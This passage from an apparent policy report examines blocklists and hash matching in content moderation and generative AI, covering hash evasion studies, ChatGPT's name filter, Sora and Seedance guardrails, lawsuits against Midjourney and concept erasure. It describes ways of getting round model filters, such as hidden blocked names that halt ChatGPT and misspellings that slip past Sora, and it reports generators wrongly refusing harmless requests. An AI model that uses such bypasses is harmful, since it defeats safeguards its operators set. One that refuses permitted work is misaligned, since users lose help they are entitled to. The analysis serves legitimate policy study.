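Losing access matters most to claimants who earn money from it. YouTube says it closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for attempted abuse of its copyright tools, but a new account is free. Losing Content ID would seriously harm a distributor. YouTube may hesitate to threaten this, however, because hundreds of honest musicians could lose their protection along with the distributor's dishonest client.

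### Incentives when an entry only blocks

A blocklist entry earns its claimant no advertising revenue, which changes who has a reason to lie. If R is the revenue from a false claim, V is what it is worth to the claimant to make the content unavailable, q is the chance of a penalty and P is its size, then

expected gain = R + V − q × P

MediaMuv gained only R. It earned money only while people played the 50,000 songs, so it would have had no reason to put them on a blocklist. The person who ordered the removal of Monitori's channel gained only V, which was apparently worth thousands of dollars to them. That motive would be just as strong with a generator. A politician could ask a developer to block their face, supposedly to prevent deepfakes, and so stop cartoonists from using the model to mock them.

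V may be even larger for a blocklist, since one entry covers a whole concept, and q is probably smaller. Shokin knew within weeks that her video was gone and could see who had claimed it. If a model refused a user's request for a figure from a Bulgarian folk tale, the user would have no claimant's name to give a reporter.

Owners of genuine rights may want exclusivity. In November 2026, Warner Bros. ordered copyright strikes over Malfoid, a gender-swapped Harry Potter character, and numerous fan art and generative AI accounts on YouTube shut down, according to The A.V. Club's *Warner Bros. order copyright strikes against Malfoid-obsessed YouTubers* (2026). Unlike MediaMuv, Warner has real rights in the films. But a blocklist would let a studio block such pictures before anyone makes them, including parodies it has no right to stop. A studio has more incentive to do this if it has licensed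 the character to one developer and wants the others to refuse to generate it. A company with a claim like Next Level's could also use a blocklist to keep a character's real creator from generating it.

A block can also pressure people to buy a licence. The Reporters' Collective, an investigative outlet, reported that the YouTuber Mohak Mangal had accused the Indian news agency ANI of using copyright strikes to sell annual subscriptions, a practice he called "extortionary". ANI maintains that it was lawfully protecting its footage. With a blocklist, a company that had once made a Robin Hood cartoon might get "Robin Hood" blocked for everyone, then charge publishers for permission to draw him. If developers begin paying the owners of listed characters each time a user generates one, R returns, and claimants will again have the motive MediaMuv had for making false claims.

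Reporting companies would also be able to sell blocklist entries. If a studio paid per entry, the company would earn as much for listing "Frozen" as for listing the public-domain tale "Rumpelstiltskin", and the developer's users would face the extra refusals.

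## Altering content to avoid or trigger a match

MediaMuv cheated a matching system by lying about who owned the songs. Other people alter the content instead of the list. Someone can evade a match by changing a listed picture until its hash is too far from the entry, although people still see the same picture. Someone can also force a match by changing a harmless picture until it matches an entry for something illegal.

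Evading a match is usually easier than forcing one, because the altered content's hash only has to move away from one entry, in any direction, while forcing a match requires a hash that lands close to a particular entry.

An attacker could alter a joke picture to match one on the list and send it to an enemy, whose account the system would flag if they shared it, or spread thousands of such pictures to overwhelm a platform's reviewers. *Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023) describes a less obvious threat, in which an attacker alters an illegal picture so that its hash matches that of a political image, then gets the illegal picture onto the list. Anyone who shares the political image will then trigger a match. Carefully checking each entry's content would not prevent this, because the analysts would see a picture that belongs on the list. To catch the attack, they would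 also have to compare the picture's hash with those of well-known harmless pictures.

### Tests of evasion and forced matches

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) tested evasion against PDQ and four simpler hashes in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*. They assumed an attacker who could compute the hash of any picture but did not know how the function worked. They built lists of 100,000 ordinary photographs and, for each function, tried to alter 10,000 of them enough to avoid a match. The attack failed on only one photograph, in one of the tests. Most of the changes were hard to see, but about a quarter of the photographs needed a larger change at PDQ's loosest threshold.

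Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted NeuralHash from a Mac, which gave them full knowledge of the function. They used 20,580 dog photographs in place of the list of abuse images. They could change the hash of all 10,000 pictures they tried, even when they required at least half of its bits to flip. They also gave most of the pictures the same hash as one of the dog photographs, though this sometimes left visible patches of colour.

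Prokos and colleagues used a copy of PhotoDNA that someone had extracted from forensic software. They took 30 random pairs of pictures and tried to make one in each pair match the other, allowing about four hours per attempt. By March 2026, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) had shown in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* that the same task took seconds or minutes on a laptop.

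| Test | Hash function | Successful evasion | Successful forced matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | PDQ and four others | Over 99.9% | Not tested |
| Struppek and colleagues | NeuralHash | 100% | 90.8% |
| Prokos and colleagues | PhotoDNA | Shown on an example | 57%, or 90% with their best version |
| Prokos and colleagues | PDQ | Not tested | 100% |
| Deryck and colleagues | PhotoDNA | At or near 100% | At or near 100% |

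These rates are for skilled attackers who had a copy of the function. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) found that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash held up well against attackers who had no inside knowledge and could not distort the picture much. The newest comparison, *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026), tested attacks on eight hashes that use neural networks. Attackers who knew everything about the system evaded it 98.6% of the time, and those without inside access did so 20.6% of the time.

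Even the lower figure is a problem for a platform, since someone whose first altered copy is caught may be able to try another. But most people who repost a listed picture probably don't try to evade matching, so a hash list can still find many copies.

### The cost of a looser threshold

Loosening the threshold in response to evasion catches copies that fell just outside it, but it also increases false matches. An attacker can then evade the new threshold by changing the picture a little more.

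Jain and colleagues estimated how many false matches there would be, assuming a list of 100,000 entries and WhatsApp's 4.5 billion pictures a day. PDQ would wrongly flag about one million pictures a day at the strictest of their three thresholds, 130 million at the middle one, and 1.6 billion, more than a third of all pictures sent, at the loosest. Even at the loosest threshold, the researchers could still disguise the photographs. A platform may well use a stricter threshold than any of these, which would reduce false matches but make evasion even easier.

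An altered copy that escapes its own entry may match another one by accident. With 500,000 entries and the loosest threshold, only 3.4% of altered copies escaped pHash, one of the other functions. pHash caught the rest because it flagged most pictures, including harmless ones. At the same threshold, it flagged 73% of harmless pictures even with only 100,000 entries.

The same trade-off appears when nobody is trying to evade detection. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran PhotoDNA on 202,599 unaltered photographs of celebrities, some of which were near-copies of one another. A slightly looser threshold reduced the share of missed near-copies from 24.1% to 17.8% but increased false matches from 1 to 32.

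If a platform loosens its matching threshold to catch a few people who alter pictures to avoid detection, the extra false matches fall mostly on users who have never done so. The evaders can adapt to the new threshold, but a parent whose holiday photograph is wrongly matched doesn't know that the threshold exists.

Waiting for several matches before acting, as Apple planned, may not help much either. Jain and colleagues compared a user who sends 1,000 harmless pictures with one who sends 900 harmless pictures and 100 altered illegal ones. Both users were about equally likely to reach any given number of matches, because the altered pictures matched barely more often than the harmless ones.

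### Using more than one hash

A platform can check each upload with two hash functions instead of one. The effect depends on whether the platform acts when either function finds a match or only when both do. Suppose that each function misses 20% of altered copies and wrongly matches one in a million harmless pictures, and that the two functions' errors are independent.

| Rule | Altered copies that escape | Harmless pictures that match |
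|---|---|---|
| One function | 20% | 1 in a million |
| Either function matches | 4% | 2 in a million |
| Both functions match | 36% | 1 in a trillion |

Requiring both functions to match makes it harder to force a match but easier to evade one. A platform could send a picture to a reviewer if either function matches, and act automatically only if both do.

However, the errors are unlikely to be independent. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) says that a change that confuses one perceptual hash is likely to confuse many others. If every copy that escaped the first function also escaped the second, the 4% in the table would be 20%, and adding the second function would not have reduced evasion.

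A second hash function protects best against forced matches if attackers cannot get hold of it. Struppek and colleagues suggest running the second function on the company's servers to check what the user's phone has flagged. The company would then need to see the pictures, which weakens the privacy that matching on the phone was meant to preserve. It would also need access to the original files to compute a second hash for every entry.

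### Better fingerprints

Newer functions handle ordinary edits better. Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, found their own function, DinoHash, significantly more robust than NeuralHash. In tests by Sun and colleagues, attackers without inside access evaded DinoHash 15.6% of the time and NeuralHash 35.2% of the time. Attackers with full knowledge evaded both every time.

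Sun and colleagues then added two defences to existing functions without retraining them. One repeats each comparison many times with small random changes to both pictures and takes the majority result. The other slightly alters the original before its owner publishes it, so that later copies are harder to push out of range. The averages across the eight functions were:

| Defence | Evasion with full knowledge | Evasion without inside access |
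|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| Repeated comparisons | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| Repeated comparisons and altered originals | 11.8% | 1.3% |

This is a large improvement, but most of the protection against attackers without inside access comes from altering the original. A film studio could alter a publicity still if it accepted some visible changes in texture with certain functions. Nobody can do this to an abuse picture that is already circulating, or to an intimate picture that a former partner has saved. For lists of such pictures, the middle row applies, and repeated comparisons need far more computing.

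The combined defence also made some functions worse at recognising copies with simple edits such as cropping and compression. One function's share of missed copies rose from 0.5% to 23.6%. A platform may be worse off with this defence, since people who make simple edits probably far outnumber people who can attack a neural network.

Another approach is to train a function so that its resistance can be proved mathematically. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CertPHash*, built the first perceptual hash with guarantees against both evasion and forced matches, provided the changes to the picture are small enough. They reported strong performance at detecting illicit content. Sun and colleagues tested two versions and got much less encouraging results. One matched 5.9% of unrelated pairs, and the other matched all of them in the configuration they used. With the added defences, no altered copy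 evaded the second version, but that would be true of any function that matches everything. Excluding this version raises the average in the bottom row from 11.8% to 13.5%.

### Human review

A reviewer can dismiss most forced matches, such as a joke picture altered to match an entry for child abuse, by looking at the picture. Prokos and colleagues regard this as the main reason that forced matches have done limited harm on platforms that scan uploads on their own servers. Where messages are encrypted, a company has to open a private picture to review it, so the user loses some privacy even if the reviewer dismisses the match.

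Someone can flood a platform with forced matches to use up reviewers' time. NCMEC's nine auditors made about 27,000 decisions per working day. At that pace, clearing 100,000 forced matches would take nearly four working days, delaying genuine cases. A platform can reduce the damage by adding each dismissed picture to an "ignore" bank like Meta's, so that nobody has to review it twice.

Reviewers do nothing about evasion, because a picture that doesn't match never reaches them.

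### Adding altered copies to the list

When a platform discovers an altered copy, perhaps because a user reports it, it can add the copy's hash to the list the same day. This works well if other people repost the file unchanged. A single new entry can then catch thousands of reposts of a video that one skilled person disguised.

It works less well against someone who keeps making new versions. Jain and colleagues made 50 altered versions of each of 100 pictures. The hashes of these versions differed from one another by roughly the matching threshold, so listing one would often fail to catch the next. The platform also can't list every version it can think of, because each entry adds false matches. In the earlier example of a billion uploads and a million entries, adding 50 versions of each entry would increase the expected false matches from 1,000 to 51,000.

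Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) found in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* that PDQ was nearly perfect on resized and converted pictures but much weaker on some other simple edits. Adding hashes for those predictable edits could help, but a platform would have to change its thresholds substantially to use them effectively.

A matching list therefore needs ongoing maintenance. Someone has to look for new versions, add them, remove entries that cause too many false matches, and send the changes to every platform that uses the list. A platform that never updated its copy would catch fewer altered copies of the listed content each year. A generator's prompt and output checks also need maintenance, and the developer can update them as users find ways around them. But the developer cannot update a model that people have already downloaded, even if someone finds a way to recover a character that was erased from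 it.

### Secrecy and outside checks

List keepers can also make evasion harder by keeping the hash function, the threshold and the list secret. The gap between 98.6% and 20.6% in the tests by Sun and colleagues suggests that secrecy helps somewhat. But secrecy is hard to maintain. Microsoft never published PhotoDNA's design and requires companies to sign a confidentiality agreement to use it, but a working copy leaked about a decade after its release. Deryck and colleagues have since written out a function that gives the same results as PhotoDNA on a large set of test pictures. Apple had even less chance of keeping NeuralHash secret, because it put the function on its customers' devices.

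The case for keeping the list itself secret is stronger, because a hash reveals something about the picture. Hawkes and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, partly recovered pictures from hashes made by PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash. Publishing StopNCII's list could therefore expose the people it is supposed to protect. An attacker with the list could also check privately whether a picture matches before uploading it, or alter other pictures to match hashes on the list.

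To measure how often PhotoDNA wrongly flags harmless pictures, a researcher needs the function, the threshold and preferably the list, which is much the same information an attacker needs. Without it, the public has to rely on figures that outsiders can't check. The European Commission has repeated an estimate that PhotoDNA's false-positive rate is at most one in 50 billion. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* cites a figure attributed to NCMEC of less than one in a trillion, but advises caution because the details are missing.

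It is unclear whether the Commission's figure of "one in 50 billion" refers to comparisons between two pictures or to pictures checked against a whole list. The photographs that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used form about 20 billion pairs, and at the stricter threshold they found one false match. If the figure refers to pairs, their result is reasonably close to it, given that it rests on a single error. If it refers to pictures checked against a list, which is how they read it, PhotoDNA's error rate was hundreds of thousands of times higher than the figure. An outsider cannot tell which reading is right, because the published estimate does not explain its method and Microsoft has not disclosed the threshold it uses.

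Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used images of celebrities because the organisations they asked for access to abuse material had not agreed by the time they submitted their paper. Apple reproduced all their NeuralHash results, which shows that a company can check outside research without publishing anything secret. Struppek and colleagues recommend that an independent body monitor the list as well. NCMEC has already let an outside company check its entries and publish the error rate. It could similarly let a laboratory measure PhotoDNA's false matches and misses on the real list and publish the results without releasing the function or any hashes.

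## Blocklists in commercial image, video and text generators

NCMEC publishes the number of hashes it shares and has let outsiders check its list. Developers of commercial generators disclose much less about their blocklists. They usually name the categories they block and sometimes describe the software, but they don't publish the entries or how often each one causes a mistaken refusal.

### What developers disclose

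OpenAI gave one of the fuller accounts of how an image generator screens requests and pictures in its 2023 system card for DALL·E 3, a report on the model's risks and safeguards. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a picture of a named politician drinking a famous brand of cola. ChatGPT can refuse, and separate software checks the wording with a classifier and with blocklists for various categories. If the request gets through, ChatGPT rewrites it, removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in generic terms, so DALL·E might receive a request for a grey-haired man in a suit with a can of fizzy drink. Other classifiers check the finished picture and can block it.

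OpenAI also said it would refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist and would keep a blocklist of living artists' names. It did not publish the names. A name should come off the list when the artist dies.

In March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT and relaxed its rule on public figures, allowing pictures of adults, within limits, unless they opted out. OpenAI had previously needed to work out who counted as a public figure. The new rule instead relied on public figures to learn that they could object, so the opt-out did not protect those who had never heard of it.

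OpenAI kept its rule on living artists, but users soon turned thousands of family photographs into scenes that looked like Studio Ghibli films. The company said it blocked the styles of individual living artists but allowed broader studio styles. Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded Ghibli and directed its best-known films, was alive, so users could ask for much the same picture by naming the studio, even though the rule blocked requests that named him.

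Midjourney, which runs a popular image generator, discloses less. Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) against the company quotes its terms and error messages. Midjourney bans nudity, explicit violence, hate speech, content that misleads about public figures, and pictures "that might be considered culturally insensitive". Its terms add that it "will block some text inputs automatically". When a prompt is refused, the user sees a message that the "AI Moderator is unsure about this prompt" and that they should try a different one. The message doesn't identify which rule the prompt may have broken, and it more or less encourages the user to rephrase, which is how people get around a list of words.

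### The name filter in ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. It would begin an answer, reach the name and stop with an error message. Users soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. OpenAI had apparently hard-coded the names into a filter separate from the language model.

Some of these entries had understandable reasons. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower in the case. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment allegation against Turley, an American law professor. Blocking a name was a quick way to stop the model from repeating a falsehood, but it also stopped voters from asking about Hood's record as mayor.

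The filter matched only the text of a name, so it affected everyone who shared that name. A teacher with a pupil called Brian Hood could not get ChatGPT to sort the class list. This was a match error, because OpenAI meant to block a different Brian Hood. The block on "David Mayer" was an entry error. OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and the company soon lifted the block.

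The filter also made it very easy to force a match. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that a blocked name in faint type in a picture could make ChatGPT stop while describing the picture. Someone could also put a blocked name at the bottom of a web page to prevent ChatGPT from summarising it. An attacker only had to know the name, whereas forcing a match on PhotoDNA takes a copy of the function and some skill.

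### Sora 2's change of policy

OpenAI released the video model Sora 2 with an app on 30 September 2025. Living people had to opt in by recording a short video of themselves and choosing who could use their likeness, but Sora could show characters until the film studios or other owners opted out. The app quickly filled with videos of SpongeBob and Pikachu.

Three days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that owners would get more detailed control over their characters, similar to the opt-in rule for people. Many requests that had worked now failed, with a message about "similarity to third-party content". Users complained that Sora was refusing harmless ideas too. Nearly every picture is similar to someone else's, and the message did not name the owner or character concerned, so users had little idea what to change.

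People still got around the blocks by avoiding the exact names. The technology site 404 Media reported that Sora refused to imitate the Nintendo game Animal Crossing but produced a convincing version of it when the prompt said "crossing aminal".

OpenAI's rule for faces also had a gap: it exempted historical figures, and users made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr. In October, the company paused videos of King at his estate's request and allowed representatives of other historical figures to opt out. Someone has to make these decisions for people who have died, but their heirs may object to accurate history lessons as well as insults.

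In December, Disney and OpenAI announced a $1 billion deal that included licences for Disney's characters. In MediaPost's *Snow White And The Seven Prompts*, a columnist then asked Sora to show Disney's Snow White in a way that might be unsuitable for young children. Sora refused, citing its rules on nudity and sexual content, and gave the same reason after the columnist explained that the video should not be sexual. Disney may well not have wanted such a video, but the columnist could not tell whether the refusal had anything to do with Disney.

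OpenAI has since withdrawn the Sora app amid legal and reputational trouble, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA to rein in its*.

### Opting out of pictures on Instagram

On 7 July 2026, Meta released Muse Image, an image model with a feature that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a generated picture. Account holders could opt out, but Meta did not tell them when somebody used their likeness, as Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported. Meta said the tool had protections against violent, sexual and defamatory pictures of real people.

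Critics objected to the feature's opt-out default. The talent agency CAA wanted "clear, documented consent" before anyone used a person's likeness, and SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, advised all Instagram users to opt out. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey report in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that Meta dropped the feature on 10 July, conceding that it had "missed the mark". Meta removed only the tagging and kept Muse Image, according to SAN's *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature*.

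Tagging an account avoids the problem that ChatGPT had with Brian Hood, because each account has a unique name. But one critic quoted by SAN asked about people, including children, who appear in someone else's public photographs without having agreed to it. They may have no account, and so no setting to change. Without notifications, even someone who would have objected strongly might never have learned that the pictures existed.

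### The studios' agreement with ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released its video model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. Users shared videos of Spider-Man and Darth Vader, and one of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt on a rooftop went viral. Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026) reports that ByteDance promised to block famous characters and celebrity deepfakes after letters from Disney and Paramount Skydance. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, sent its own letter on 20 February, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

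On 17 August, the MPA and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding on guardrails for Seedance and ByteDance's image model Seedream in TikTok, the video editor CapCut and other apps. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines around* (2026) notes that newer versions of both models already had stronger protections. The MPA says ByteDance took its feedback into account, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026).

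TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* notes that neither side published the details. The Next Web objects that outsiders therefore can't assess the guardrails, and that ByteDance could quietly loosen them. ByteDance could also make them too strict without announcing it. Users can't check whether the guardrails make any allowance for parody or, if the studios supplied a list of characters, whether it includes any whose copyright has expired.

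Seedance 2.0 refused at least one request that looks harmless. In *AI video supertest*, the newsletter writer dantaylorwatt asked several models to show an elderly woman with an initialled ring in a room full of toy ducks and Christmas crackers, who then removes someone's appendix. Seedance refused, listing copyrighted characters, brands and real people among the possible reasons. The prompt named none of these. The surgery or the initials on the ring may have triggered the filter, but a user can't tell what did.

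### Why a list of names misses some requests and refuses others

Before suing Midjourney, Disney and Universal sent it examples of the characters it was generating, including Rocket from *Guardians of the Galaxy* and Hiccup and Toothless from *How to Train Your Dragon*. All three names are ordinary words, so a filter that blocked "toothless" would also block a request for a picture of a toothless newborn smiling.

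A developer can reduce these mistakes by requiring a second word, such as the title of the film:

| Request | Filter for "rocket" | Filter for "rocket" plus "Guardians" or "Marvel" |
|---|---|---|
| A rocket on its launch pad | Refuses by mistake | Allows |
| Rocket from *Guardians of the Galaxy* | Refuses | Refuses |
| A bad-tempered raccoon in a space suit with a huge gun | Allows | Allows |

The second filter handles the launch pad correctly, but neither filter catches the raccoon, which the model may well draw as Rocket. A language model that read the whole request might guess which character the user had in mind, but it would then have to decide whether to refuse someone who may simply have thought of an armed raccoon.

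In 2024 tests by He and colleagues, one open model drew four-fifths as many characters from descriptions as from names. A filter that blocked every name would therefore stop only a fifth of the characters that names would have produced, if every refused user then wrote a description as good as the researchers'. A name filter probably stops more in practice, because many users will give up or write a worse description. The study also found that rewriting prompts was not enough by itself but worked much better with a negative prompt, a list of words that the model steers the picture away from.

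Those models are now old, but newer ones still draw characters that users haven't named. In October 2026, Deadline reported on a test of 15 image and video models by VN.ai, a company that sells copyright checks for generative AI. According to Фильм Про's Russian summary of the report, *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, all 15 produced protected characters at least once without being given their names. Midjourney v8.1 did so most often. Seedance 2.5 had improved noticeably since the studios' letters.

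A model that drew a protected character in only one of every 100 such requests would still have a 95% chance of failing at least once in a test of 300 requests. VN.ai also has a commercial interest in finding infringement. The models' ranking and Seedance's improvement are more informative than the fact that all 15 failed.

VN.ai separately measured "brand safety", meaning whether a model would put a famous character in an unsuitable scene, such as one with violence or drugs. Midjourney did this for 37% of text prompts. MiniMax H3, a Chinese video model, did so in 55% of cases when starting from a picture. We can't use these figures to rank the models because the tasks were different, and they don't measure how often the models drew protected characters.

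A name filter does not help when a user uploads a picture of Shrek and asks the model to animate him. Ordinary matching can help, because the upload may be a copy of a publicity still that the studio has already put on a matching list. The developer would still need a character recogniser to catch fan drawings and photographs of toys.

A model that refused every request would score perfectly on all of VN.ai's measures. Testers therefore also need to submit harmless requests that resemble the blocked ones, such as the rocket on its launch pad and the newborn baby, and count how many the model refuses.

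### Who can complain

Copyright owners are beginning to get formal ways to complain about generators. Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023, alleging that its chatbot, Claude, reproduced their song lyrics. In January 2025, a federal judge approved an agreement that settled part of the dispute. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails and apply them to new models. If the publishers find that lyrics are getting past the guardrails, they can notify Anthropic in writing. Anthropic must then investigate and reply in detail, saying either how and when it will address the problem or that it does not intend to.

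The guardrails themselves remain undisclosed, but the procedure is in a public court document, which is more than the MPA and ByteDance have offered.

Lyrics are easier to protect than characters because their wording is fixed. Software can compare a chatbot's answer with the words of a listed song, much as Content ID compares a video with a reference file. Exceptions are harder to handle. A student may be entitled to quote two lines of a song in an essay, but if Claude refuses to supply them, the publishers have no reason to report the refusal and the student has no way to report it under the agreement.

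The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives many more owners a way to complain. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign its copyright chapter commit to proportionate safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing training data. They must also name a contact and accept electronic complaints from affected rightsholders and their representatives, such as the societies that collect royalties for musicians. They have to act on complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or they have already answered the same one.

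This commitment covers only infringing outputs, so the code does not require a developer to refuse a lawful parody. If the developer refuses one anyway, the user cannot use the complaint route, because it is for rightsholders. The EU rules that let people challenge a platform's removals do not seem to apply either, since they protect content that a user has already supplied. YouTube lets an uploader dispute a likeness claim, but a user whose request is refused by a generator can usually only press a feedback button or write to customer support.

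The Concord procedure would suit users whose requests were refused quite well. The teacher in Boston who wanted the 1926 version of Winnie-the-Pooh could send a notice with the book's publication date, and the developer would have to correct the entry or explain in writing why it would not. A large developer could not investigate every refusal, but it could group complaints by entry and start with the entries that had the most complaints.

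### The lawsuits against Midjourney

The film studios' lawsuits against Midjourney are partly about whether a generator needs to block characters at all. Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, arguing that Midjourney could easily reject prompts for their characters and screen finished pictures, because it already filtered out nudity and violence. They also said it had ignored their requests to do so. Warner Bros. sued in September, accusing Midjourney of choosing to offer "zero protection for copyright owners", according to IPWatchdog's *Warner Bros. Complaint Alleges Midjourney’s Copyright Infringement is ‘Systematic’ and ‘Willful’* (2025).

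Midjourney answered that it cannot actively police tens of millions of users and relies on notices from copyright owners, as Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) reported. Notices work poorly for a generator because another subscriber can generate a new picture of Shrek a minute after Midjourney deletes one.

Filtering is harder than the studios make it sound. Software can detect nudity from a picture alone, but the picture doesn't show who owns a character or whether the user has a licence. Yelena Ambartsumian, a lawyer interviewed by Bloomberg, thought that filters would improve Midjourney's legal position but said that deciding whether an output infringes "is not so simple". The studios attached lists of their works to the complaint and described them as representative and "non-exhaustive". Such lists may be enough for a lawsuit,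 but a developer could not build a complete filter from them.

In March 2026, the US Supreme Court made one of the studios' claims harder to win with its ruling in *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider whose customers shared music illegally. *In Vacating $1 Billion Judgment, the Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement* (Rzonca, Jacobs and Simler, 2026) explains that a company is now liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it induced them to infringe or if its service is tailored to infringement. A developer would probably not be liable under this test for merely knowing that some users are generating Shrek and doing nothing about it. It might be liable if it advertised the ability to copy famous characters, as the studios accuse MiniMax of doing with the slogan "a Hollywood studio in your pocket".

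In July, Midjourney asked the court to reject the contributory infringement claim under *Cox* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment on the*, 2026). The studios replied that they had described plenty of evidence of intent, and that the motion ignored their separate claim of vicarious liability (MLex, *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney*, 2026). Midjourney maintained that nothing they described amounted to "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026).

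If Midjourney wins this motion, developers will have one less legal reason to block characters, but the studios can still argue that Midjourney itself makes the infringing copies. Their vicarious claim depends on whether Midjourney could control its users' infringement and profited from it. Midjourney's existing nudity filter supports that claim by showing that the company can control what its model produces.

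The motion was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). On 29 September, a magistrate judge had approved a procedure for Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers the pictures and videos it used to train its models, along with their captions. The captions could be useful evidence about filtering, since He and colleagues linked the most effective descriptions to training captions. The studios could use them to show which ordinary words make Midjourney generate Shrek, and Midjourney could use them to build a filter that recognises descriptions of him.

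## Erasing thousands of concepts from a model's weights

A model can still draw Shrek even if a filter recognises descriptions of him. Concept erasure changes the model's weights so that even a prompt with his name should produce something else. Researchers have tried this on more than 2,000 celebrities, artistic styles and characters. Removing one character without altering others is hard because a model doesn't store each one separately.

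### How a prompt steers the picture

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at a time, guided by the prompt at every step, until a picture appears. Before the first step, a text encoder turns each word of the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. Words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open model from 2022 used in most erasure tests, each embedding has 768 numbers.

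Layers called cross-attention then connect the words to parts of the picture. Each layer multiplies an embedding c by two matrices, which are grids of weights, to produce a key and a value:

key = Wₖc  and  value = Wᵥc

The layer computes a query for each region of the unfinished picture. It compares the queries with the keys to determine which words matter in each region, then adds those words' values to that region. With the prompt "Mario on a beach", the key for "Mario" helps determine where he appears, and the value helps determine what he looks like.

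To erase Mario, a developer can change the two matrices so that "Mario" produces the key and value that "plumber" produced before the edit. For an artistic style, the substitute can be as general as "art", which replaces the illustrator Kelly McKernan's name in one example.

### Editing the weights in one calculation

That example comes from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), who introduced a method called UCE in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*. UCE takes a list E of concepts to erase, each with a substitute, and a list P of concepts to preserve. Let W₀ be one of the original matrices, cᵢ the embedding of a target concept and sᵢ that of its substitute. UCE looks for the new matrix W that minimises

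Σ_E ‖Wcᵢ − W₀sᵢ‖² + Σ_P ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖²

The first sum measures how far each target still is from its substitute, and the second measures how far the preserved concepts have moved. A formula gives the answer without any training:

W = (Σ_E W₀sᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ) (Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

Here ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The whole edit takes less than a minute.

The trouble with this is easiest to see if embeddings have two numbers instead of 768. Suppose Mario, the target, is at (1, 0) and his brother Luigi is at (0.8, 0.6). The developer wants to move the output for Mario by an amount d, which is the difference between Mario and a plumber, and changes the matrix only along Mario's direction:

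W = W₀ + d × (1, 0)

The output for any concept now moves by d times that concept's first number. Mario's output moves by d and Luigi's by 0.8d, even though Luigi was not a target for erasure.

The developer could put Luigi on the list of concepts to preserve. UCE would then find an edit that moves Mario by d and leaves Luigi alone:

W = W₀ + d × (1, −1.33)

But if Wario, another Nintendo character, is at (0.8, −0.6), he now moves by 1.6d. Protecting Luigi has doubled the damage to Wario.

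| Concept | Position | Moved by the first edit | Moved by the edit that protects Luigi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | (1, 0) | 1 × d | 1 × d |
| Luigi | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 × d | 0 |
| Wario | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 × d | 1.6 × d |

With 768 numbers there is much more room to avoid neighbouring concepts, but at most 768 directions can be independent, so a developer with 1,000 concepts to erase or preserve has to compromise.

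Small movements also add up as the list grows. Suppose the word "man" has an overlap of only 0.1 with each of 50 celebrities, whose directions are independent. If all 50 edits push the output the same way, "man" moves five times as far as any one celebrity (50 × 0.1). If they push in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, but "man" still moves about 0.7 times as far (√50 × 0.1). When concepts are erased one after another, a later edit can also disturb an earlier one. For example, moving Luigi after Mario moves Mario again, by 80% of Luigi's shift.

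Gandikota and colleagues measured the effect on a list of 1,000 artists, erasing some and preserving the rest. They then generated pictures from captions of everyday scenes. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, so higher is better. FID measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from real ones, so lower is better.

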